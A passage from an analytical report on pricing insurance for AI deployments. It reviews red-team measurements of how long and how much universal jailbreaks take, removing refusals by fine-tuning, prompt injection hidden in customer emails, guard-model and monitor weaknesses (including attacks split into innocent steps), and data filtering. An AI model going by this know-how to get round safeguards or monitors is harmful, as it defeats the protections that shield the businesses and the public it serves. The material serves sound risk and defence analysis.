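The case for preparing early rests on the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, freezing construction projects and grounding aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way and the economy slowed.

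If developers expect a government backstop to pay for the worst disasters, they have less reason to prevent them. Trout calls this charity hazard. Charging developers for the protection would help, but the government would then face the same pricing problem as an insurer. Whether a backstop compensates victims like the clinic depends on its design, since one that only reimburses insurers would pay nothing to a clinic without insurance.

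All three remedies are mainly for catastrophes. Most of the autumn thefts were too small to trigger them, and victims of losses that size still depend mainly on their own insurance and security.

### What a crude price could do

Many of these schemes depend on insurers being able to tell careful AI firms from careless ones. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt, based on the experience of cybersecurity, that insurers could price the risk of individual AI firms well enough to make them safer. CSIS is more hopeful about insurance, but it also reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify policyholders' security that would let insurers reduce risk as well as price it.

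One reply is that an imprecise price can still reduce harm. Trout distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A car insurer that can't observe how well people drive can still charge by the mile, and people will drive less. Trout thinks care is harder for insurers to assess than the amount of activity, and that insurers who can improve care can usually influence the amount of activity too. By the same reasoning, an insurer that couldn't judge a developer's safeguards could charge a flat fee for each release of powerful open weights, and developers would release fewer of them.

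A flat fee may stop the wrong releases. Suppose one developer is considering a release with $5 million of expected harm and another is considering one with $75 million. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges both the average, $40 million.

If each developer would earn $30 million from its release, both cancel their releases. Counting only the developers' earnings and the harm, society loses $25 million from the first cancellation and gains $45 million from the second, so the crude fee does some good. But if the second developer would earn $60 million, it pays the fee and releases its model anyway, while the safer developer still cancels. The fee then leaves society $25 million worse off, and the insurer has collected $40 million for a risk that will cost it $75 million on average. These figures exclude the benefit to people who would have used the weights for free, which could be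 much larger than the developer's earnings.

A crude price on releases is hard to defend unless most releases would do more harm than good. That might be true of models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not be true of models that mostly answer questions about parcels.

A surcharge on B is a worse tool than a fee on releases, even for someone who wants fewer open models. It would discourage lawful businesses from using weights that are already public. It might eventually make releases less attractive to developers that hope to sell hosting or support to firms like B, but the effect would be small because B pays nothing for its download. Firms could also easily avoid the surcharge because, as CSIS complains, insurers can't see which models their customers run.

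## How much harder safeguards make misuse

Whether Retailer B should pay more depends partly on k, the number by which misuse losses grow when a system lacks safeguards. The values of k in the earlier pricing table were made up. Nobody has measured the real value, though researchers have measured how capable models are and how long it takes to get past their safeguards.

Either measurement is easily mistaken for k. Capability is what a model can do without safeguards. Effort is the time, money or skill an attacker needs to get the model's help, and harm is what the victims lose. If a jailbreak that used to take ten minutes now takes seven hours, effort has risen about 40-fold, but capability has not changed, and harm may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

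### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its experts attack each model's safeguards and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts defeated the first model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. They needed more than seven hours to defeat the second model's, and they had to invent a new attack to do it. The first attack worked on 98% of harmful requests and the second on 89%.

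By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The newer safeguards made the attack take much longer, but a successful attack still extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The same report contains three comparisons that matter more for pricing.

| What differed | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
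| The provider (biological requests) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The type of request (same model) | 10 minutes for a non-biological request | 5 hours for biological requests |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

How much harder closed models are to misuse varies by provider and subject, so the 15-fold difference in the last row can mislead on its own. One provider's safeguards lasted only 30 minutes, hardly longer than the open-weight model's. Safeguards that lasted five hours on biology lasted only ten minutes on another subject, and most misuse of a retailer's agent would be unrelated to biology.

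The 20 minutes may also owe something to direct access to the weights, which a customer typing into B's chat window doesn't have.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) calls attack time a fairly rough metric and credits the improvement to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. Greater capability has not by itself made models much safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard ability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. An insurer therefore can't assume that a more capable model has better safeguards.

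AISI's 2026 results follow the same pattern. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a poorer guide to what an attack costs.

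OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. At Sol's 41%, two attempts would give better than even odds. Real attempts are not independent, and on a hosted service each failure leaves a record that could lead the provider to close the attacker's account.

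### Why a reusable jailbreak is cheap

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it many times and pass it on. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find costs $700, and one that takes ten minutes costs about $17. If a gang uses the jailbreak 1,000 times before the provider blocks it, the harder one costs 70 cents per use and the easier one about 2 cents. Neither cost would deter a gang that expects to make $50 per use.

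If the provider blocks the harder jailbreak after ten uses, it costs $70 per use and the thefts are no longer profitable. The same safeguard could be nearly worthless or quite effective, depending on how quickly the provider notices and fixes the problem. AISI's times don't account for the speed of that response. No provider can block a criminal who has a private copy of the weights, so the cost per use keeps falling.

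### Closed models that cost $58 to break

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures effort in dollars. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested four closed models with combinations of mostly public jailbreaking techniques, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 designed by experts. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

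| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs, which come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are minimums. After 1,000 random attempts with no success, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes success rates of up to almost 0.4%, or about one in 260. The dollar figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. Expertise helps a lot, since about 77% of the expert combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones.

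An insurer that gave every closed model the same discount would treat a $58 jailbreak and a $14,000 one as equal. The gap between the best and worst closed models here is more than 200-fold, far larger than AISI's 15-fold gap between an open-weight model and a well-defended closed one. (The two ratios use different units, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

Even the $14,000 figure should be treated with caution. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them in both within hours. This is probably partly because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses. AISI also tested the models before release, and OpenAI fixed the problems AISI reported. Still, six hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000, so the leaderboard is more reliable for identifying weak safeguards than for confirming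 that safeguards are strong.

FAR.AI has also tested an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing. The researchers used DeepSeek's official hosted service, where the provider could add classifiers and monitoring. The result is therefore evidence of how little protection that host supplied, not of the effect of downloading the weights.

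### What the models can do

An attacker gains little from jailbreaking a model that can't do the task. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a score of 32% for K3, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June. The scores include credit for partial progress. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

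The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

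K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. The institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. Few criminals will ever have access to the closed models in that form, whereas K3 was tested much as a criminal would find it. The scores show that K3 was worse at hacking, but they don't show that a criminal would get more help from the public version of a closed model. K3 might well be more useful for a task that the closed model's safeguards block.

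The same caution applies to December's most striking result. AISI built a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows how much now depends on OpenAI's safeguards, but it did not measure how well they work.

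### The open-weight lag

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail by finding the closed model that each one matches and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The security company F5 cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

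The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Safeguards barely slowed the testing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again.

This lag is shorter than the term of most insurance policies. Suppose an insurer writes a one-year policy on the day a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability. If the lag holds, criminals will have an open-weight model with the same ability for the last five to eight months of the policy.

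AISI's estimate may not hold. AISI warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. K3 completed none of the 41 browser attacks, which suggests that open-weight models had not matched that jump by July. Developers have since released newer models of both kinds, including GLM-5.3 (open-weight) and GPT-6 Astra (closed). GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own testing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

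### The same model with and without a filter

Comparing K3 with an American model doesn't separate the effect of safeguards from differences in the models' abilities. A better test would run the same weights with and without the provider's safeguards. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 comes close to this, but nobody in that test tried to get around the safeguards.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared an open-weight model on Moonshot's own hosted service, which had a filter, with the official weights on another company's servers, which did not. The filtered system refused 98% of unsafe requests, compared with 86.5% for the unfiltered model. It also refused 70% of harmless requests, compared with 4%.

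In those numbers, the share of unsafe requests that got through was 2% with the filter and 13.5% without it, nearly seven times as high. The audit can't give an insurer a reliable figure for the filter's effect, because the filtered setup also had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and the unfiltered one had it switched off. Either change could explain the difference. The refusal test used plain requests, and Agarwal reports a single score for resistance to jailbreaks, not one for each setup. An appendix gives refusal figures that do not obviously match those in the main results. The audit has a single author, and its limitations section is blank.

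It is more convincing as a warning that crude filters block harmless requests. A system that refuses 70% of them would be useless for customer service. Moonshot's filter also returned nothing for 93% of the harmless items in a biology test, while AISI and CAISI met no effective resistance on hacking tasks. If the same filter was active in both tests, how much it blocked depended heavily on the subject.

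### What a criminal can use instead

A safeguard on one model can prevent only the harm that a criminal couldn't cause with another. Suppose a gang would steal $50,000 a month without AI, $80,000 with the best unguarded open-weight model and $100,000 with a closed model that had no safeguards. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would cut the gang's takings from $100,000 to $80,000, preventing $20,000 of the $50,000 that AI could add. Those safeguards would prevent less theft as open-weight models catch up with the closed model.

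The substitute doesn't have to be open-weight. A gang that Fable 5 turns away could try Grok 4.5.

Anthropic built this reasoning into the severity scale for jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The June 2026 proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
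- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can find or obtain it.

The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 scores low on capability gain because weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

Under the first criterion, a jailbreak counts as less severe when a rival releases a capable unguarded model, even though the safeguard has failed just as badly. This is convenient for developers, but the criterion is also reasonable if the aim is to decide which failures endanger the public. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, made a related point about FAR.AI's results for Gemini, saying that not all jailbreaks are equally severe.

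A criminal refused by one model will not always succeed with another. They may give up, or someone may notice them trying several models. At the frontier, there may be no equivalent substitute for several months. AISI calls this gap an adaptation buffer and argues that defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available. On this view, safeguards mostly delay misuse, and the delay could help the dental clinic a lot if it installs its updates.

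The argument fails completely when the target is the deployer's own agent. A fraudster who wants a refund from Retailer A has to persuade A's agent to pay it. An unguarded copy of Kimi K3 may help the fraudster write the messages, but it has no authority to send A's money. Similarly, a thief who wants the customer records that B's agent can look up has to persuade that agent to release them. These losses fall on the retailers' own policies, and the safeguards on each agent matter for them however many unguarded models exist.

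So an insurer should not use the capability-gain score to rate a deployer. A trick that makes A's agent approve false refunds might score close to zero on that criterion, because the fraudster learns nothing new from it, and still cost the insurer more than any other jailbreak on A's policy. Ease of weaponization and discoverability are more useful, because a trick that works the first time and is widely shared on social media will produce more claims.

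### From a harmful answer to actual harm

AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The best direct test of this is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

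This is surprising given how well models do on written tests. AISI reported at the end of 2025 that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Evidently good written advice doesn't always lead to good lab work, so an insurer that treated every dangerous answer as a potential claim would greatly overstate the risk.

But a trial of this size could miss a meaningful effect. If each group had about 76 people, and 5 finished without AI and 10 finished with it, the completion rate would be twice as high with AI, but the difference would not be statistically significant. The trial also cannot show how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice, or how much even the older ones would help a trained biologist. And because it tested AI help as a whole, it does not isolate the effect of safeguards.

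The finding does not carry over to hacking either. A novice in a laboratory has to pipette the liquids, but an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so manual skill is not an obstacle and the victim's defences matter more. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a perfect score does not measure an agent's chance of breaking into a well-run company.

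### How effort could translate into k

A simple model shows how much room this leaves. Let R be the effort needed to misuse a guarded system divided by the effort needed to misuse an unguarded one. Let s be how sensitive misuse losses are to effort, so that

k = R^s

Making misuse 15 times harder cuts losses from misuse 15-fold if s is 1, but leaves them unchanged if s is 0, because the extra effort doesn't deter attackers. In the table, R comes from AISI's comparisons and the values of s are guesses. The table also assumes that misuse causes 10% of a guarded system's losses.

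| Sensitivity (s) | k if R = 15 | Surcharge | k if R = 40 | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 140% | 40 | 390% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 29% | 6.3 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 7% | 2.1 | 11% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

How much extra effort deters people matters more here than whether that effort rises 15-fold or 40-fold, and no published test measures it. The deterrent effect is probably large for a bored customer who tries a trick or two on a retailer's chatbot, and small for a gang that can use one jailbreak for thousands of thefts.

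The retailers' R may also be far below 15. The large ratios come from biological requests and the best-defended closed models, and for one of the models that did well on biology, the safeguards against another kind of request took only ten minutes to bypass. Leading developers have since extended their strictest safeguards to hacking, but these still mostly don't cover refund fraud. If A's agent and B's agent are equally easy to talk into a false refund, R is 1 for that loss, and so is k, whatever the value of s. An insurer could check this by running the same fraud attempts against both agents.

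## How far a deployer can replace missing safeguards

Retailer B can buy or build many of the safeguards its downloaded model lacked, and its customers cannot remove a filter that runs on B's server. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a harder job, because any protection it adds has to keep working on the attacker's own machine.

Success at either job is weak evidence of success at the other. B's chat window could be safe even if nobody ever made weights tamper-proof, and B's premium depends mainly on the safeguards B installs.

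### Guard models

A guard model is a safety classifier that a business can run alongside its main model. Alibaba's Qwen team offers one, Qwen3Guard, as a free download in three sizes. According to the team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the guard receives a list of forbidden categories and the conversation so far, then labels the latest message safe, controversial or unsafe. The deployer can block controversial messages (strict mode) or allow them (loose mode). Another version checks an answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

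The categories include violence, hacking, self-harm, personal data and, for incoming messages, jailbreaks. None of them clearly covers a customer who lies about a missing parcel.

A guard's score depends heavily on the choice of mode. The team scores its guards by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful content or raises false alarms. In strict mode, the largest version scored 91.4 on one set of prompts and 68.9 on another. In loose mode, it scored 76.0 and 82.8 on the same sets. The report's average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each test, but a deployer has to choose a mode before it knows what its customers will type.

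B could also use a filter run by another company. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists Amazon's paid Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's free Moderation API. B would then send its customers' messages to that company, which it may have wanted to avoid by running its own model.

Three recent tests of guardrails show how much the results vary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, which include offensive statements as well as dangerous requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a whole system, in which the decision model Jev screened requests to a small open-weight model.

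| Guard | Test | Harmful items stopped | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Young | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard | Young | 78.0% | 8.2% |
| WildGuard | Hu | 89.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Young | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Hu | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Hu | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Jev, with the model's own refusals | Cognetti and Krishnamachari | 97.6% | 10.8% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful items in one test and two-thirds in the other, so an insurer can't infer a product's detection rate from a single study.

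The Jev result is the most encouraging. The small model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts without the guard and 2.4% with it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, though those prompts were chosen to sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. A less strict setup blocked only the most suspicious prompts outright and checked the model's answers to the doubtful ones. It let through 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones.

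But the harmful prompts in that test were mostly blunt requests, and a fraudster would be more careful. Young found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 new ones, possibly because its training data included the public prompts. Many of the new prompts hid a bad purpose behind ordinary business language. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A retailer should expect requests like this much more than requests for bomb instructions.

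The size of that fall is uncertain. Young wrote the new prompts for the study, and one of the published examples is a question about what protects against social engineering, a question that a good guard should probably allow.

### The price of false alarms

A guard's false alarms can cost a shop more than the misuse it prevents. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its developers' own guard blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless text queries from real traffic. Rates can be higher for other guards. In *Exstill* (2026), which compares public guards with its developers' own, two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of a set of harmless items. The rate also depends on language, and *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts.

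If B's filter wrongly blocks 3.69% of its 100,000 conversations a year and each mistake takes $5 of extra staff time, false alarms cost B about $18,450 a year. In the earlier pricing example, missing safeguards added only about $92 to B's premium, so B would do better to pay the surcharge. False alarms would cost less than that only if the filter blocked fewer than 19 harmless conversations a year. Questions about parcels rarely look dangerous, so the real rate would probably be well below 3.69%, but it would have to be about 200 times lower to bring the cost down to $92.

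B does have one advantage over a general provider: it knows what its agent is for. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter tuned to the purpose of a particular application. In testing, the untuned filter caught 747 of 996 bad messages. Adding a description of what the application should do raised this to 897, and refining the description raised it to 949. The final version wrongly blocked 36 of 1,004 harmless messages, one fewer than the untuned filter. A list of forbidden topics caught only 508 bad messages and wrongly blocked 87 harmless ones.

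Some of the bad messages were just off topic, such as a shopper asking for homework help. These are easy to catch and rarely lead to a claim. A false refund request is on topic, so a filter for off-topic messages might miss it.

Adding more filters may not help much either. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around an older open-weight model and attacked them. On 800 adversarial prompts, four of the seven almost never changed the model's answer, while a guard model blocked 786. An automated attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, 3% with the guard model alone and 2.3% with all seven. The full set also wrongly refused far more harmless prompts than the safeguards' individual results would have led one to expect. An insurer that gave credit for each safeguard would have given it for four that had almost no effect on the adversarial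 prompts.

Even the good layer worked better against some attackers than others. An attack in which a second AI model rewrote the prompts got past the guard 19% of the time, using a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

### Separating instructions from data

Guard models are often poor at spotting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that a classifier built to detect injections caught 99.4% of the attacks in one collection, while Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4%. The classifier also flagged 47% of one set of harmless texts. Both models are heuristic filters, which look for signs of an attack and can miss a reworded one.

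CaMeL, the design mentioned earlier that separates commands from outside data, limits what hidden instructions can do even if nobody notices them. Suppose a member of B's staff asks the agent to read the day's complaints and refund any order that the courier has marked as lost. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design, which would work roughly like this:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the emails, and writes a short program: collect the order numbers, check each with the courier, refund the lost ones.
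2. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns the order numbers. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. One rule might be that refunds go only to the card that paid.

If an email contains a hidden command to send out the customer list, the command has no effect, because the program has no step that sends the list and the model that read the command can't add one. The email could still supply the wrong order number, so the checks in the third step matter.

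According to the same paper, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several heuristic defences, with a fairly modest loss in the agent's ability to finish its tasks.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem for a shop because the user in a customer-service chat is a stranger. A fraudster can ask for a refund openly, without hiding the instruction. Retailer B would have to treat customers' messages as untrusted too, and rely on its own rules about when to pay. Retailer A could build the same system around a closed model, so an insurer that gives credit for this design should give it to either retailer.

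### Permissions and logs

Permission limits may be the most useful protection to an insurer. If B's software lets the agent see only the signed-in customer's orders, no prompt can make it reveal someone else's. If the software caps refunds at $50 each and 100 refunds a day, B can't lose more than $5,000 a day in refunds, whatever the agent does. The insurer can check these limits without knowing anything about the model.

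Logs help only if a person or another program checks them in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring setups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents at work. They scored each monitor on how reliably it rated harmful transcripts as more suspicious than harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On prompt injection, monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99, compared with 0.52 for those that judged the content of the conversation. B's monitor should therefore check for actions such as unusual refunds more than for unusual wording.

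Monitoring also has to be quick. In the injection transcripts, typically only two messages separated the agent's first harmful commitment from the finished act, so the money would already be gone by the time of a nightly review. Attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps unfolded more slowly, but every monitor was poor at flagging them at the right point.

### What B still cannot see

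Suppose a fraud ring tries a new trick three times at each of 1,000 shops. A shop that runs its own model sees three odd conversations among 100,000 and probably ignores them. A provider that hosted the model for all 1,000 shops would see 3,000 nearly identical conversations and could block the trick everywhere at once. Fixes for self-hosted systems spread slowly. Tse and colleagues count this loss of visibility among the main risks of open release.

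B can recover some of this by renting a filter from a company that sees many customers' traffic. The gap may also be smaller than it seems, since a provider notices refund fraud only if it looks for it.

The insurer also loses a way to monitor B's controls. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers to monitor policyholders' controls, but nobody outside B's business can observe its system, so B would have to share its own logs.

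### Protection that has to survive its owner

None of these measures helps a developer stop criminals from misusing a model it has published. That protection has to be in the weights, and developers have tried two main ways of putting it there.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model's dangerous abilities hard to recover. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving the rest alone. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that researchers could consistently undo existing methods with at most several hundred steps of further training.

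The other is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology, then used a small classifier to decide which documents with at least two such terms to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

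The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but scored much lower on dangerous biology. They still scored lower after researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as the tamper-resistant methods could withstand.

That is a real improvement, but the attack was cheap. The training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a web search might. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied information at once.

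OpenAI had less success with its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. Wallace and colleagues also showed that an attacker could train away gpt-oss's refusals almost completely without making it less capable.

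These results conflict less than they seem to. If 40 documents explain a technique, a model that reads 20 of them will probably still learn it, so halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than trying to remove the subject. OpenAI also compared two different models, and the differences between them could have hidden a small effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its results are sensitive to how developers do it. They add that nobody knows whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

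How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues' 2026 review finds that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering. Filtering does not produce lasting protection against toxic language or a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It looks even less promising for fraud, since a model that can write a delivery notice can also write a fake one. Filtering therefore seems to work best against biological weapons, which are very unlikely to lead to a claim on a retailer's insurance policy.

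A model's large size offers some protection for now. Tse and colleagues point out that retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. But a single person who succeeds can share the modified copy with everyone else.

### When harmless training weakens a model

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues matters more to an honest business. They took models protected by circuit breaking and trained them further on Wikipedia text. This training wasn't meant to restore dangerous knowledge, but the protection quickly stopped working. Data filtering kept working because the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

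The same could happen to B if it retrained its model on customer conversations. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard evaluations often miss this kind of damage. B should at least run the same harmful prompts, including attempts at refund fraud, before and after each round of training.

A separate guard model is useful because training the main model doesn't change the guard, but it won't fully make up for the refusals the main model loses. Suppose the main model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the guard stops 80% of the rest, so 2% get through. If further training cuts refusals to 50% and the guard works as before, 10% get through, five times as many.

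### The adjusted premium

In the earlier formula, k was the number by which misuse losses grow without safeguards. Let r be the share of the lost protection that B restores. The multiplier then becomes

k′ = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − r)

and the premium ratio is 1 − m + mk′, where m is still misuse's share of a guarded system's losses. With k at 10 and m at 20%, the bare system's ratio was 2.8.

| Share of protection restored (r) | Adjusted multiplier (k′) | Premium ratio |
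|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If B restores 90% of the missing protection, its surcharge falls from 180% to 18%. An insurer that still priced B as if it had added no safeguards would charge more than twice the right price.

Using a guard model's detection rate as r would be a mistake. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that the guard stops in a test, while r is based on losses and compares B with a guarded system instead of a perfect one. With k at 10, a guard that prevented 81% of the bare system's misuse losses would reduce them from 10 to 1.9, giving an r of 0.9. With k at 2, preventing half of the losses would give an r of 1.

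The larger uncertainty is whether the guard will work on new kinds of attack. Suppose it prevents 90% of misuse losses while criminals use familiar tricks, but only a third once they find new ones. Young's results suggest a gap of this kind. With k at 10 and m at 20%, the right premium ratio would be 1.00 in the first case and about 2.13 in the second, even though B's software would be the same in both.

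B could also be safer than A. If tight refund rules and a filter tailored to the shop cut B's misuse losses to half of A's, k′ is 0.5 and B should pay 10% less. The discount would disappear if A adopted the same rules, which it could do.

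## What insurers can measure and what they charge for today

An insurer can reward Retailer B for good filters or strict refund limits only if it can check them. Most insurers had not started checking such safeguards by late 2026. They either treated AI as part of an ordinary technology policy or sought permission to exclude it. A few sold dedicated AI cover and asked about the system, but there is no public sign that any charged a separate rate for open-weight models.

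### The new exclusions

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for insurance agents, describes them:

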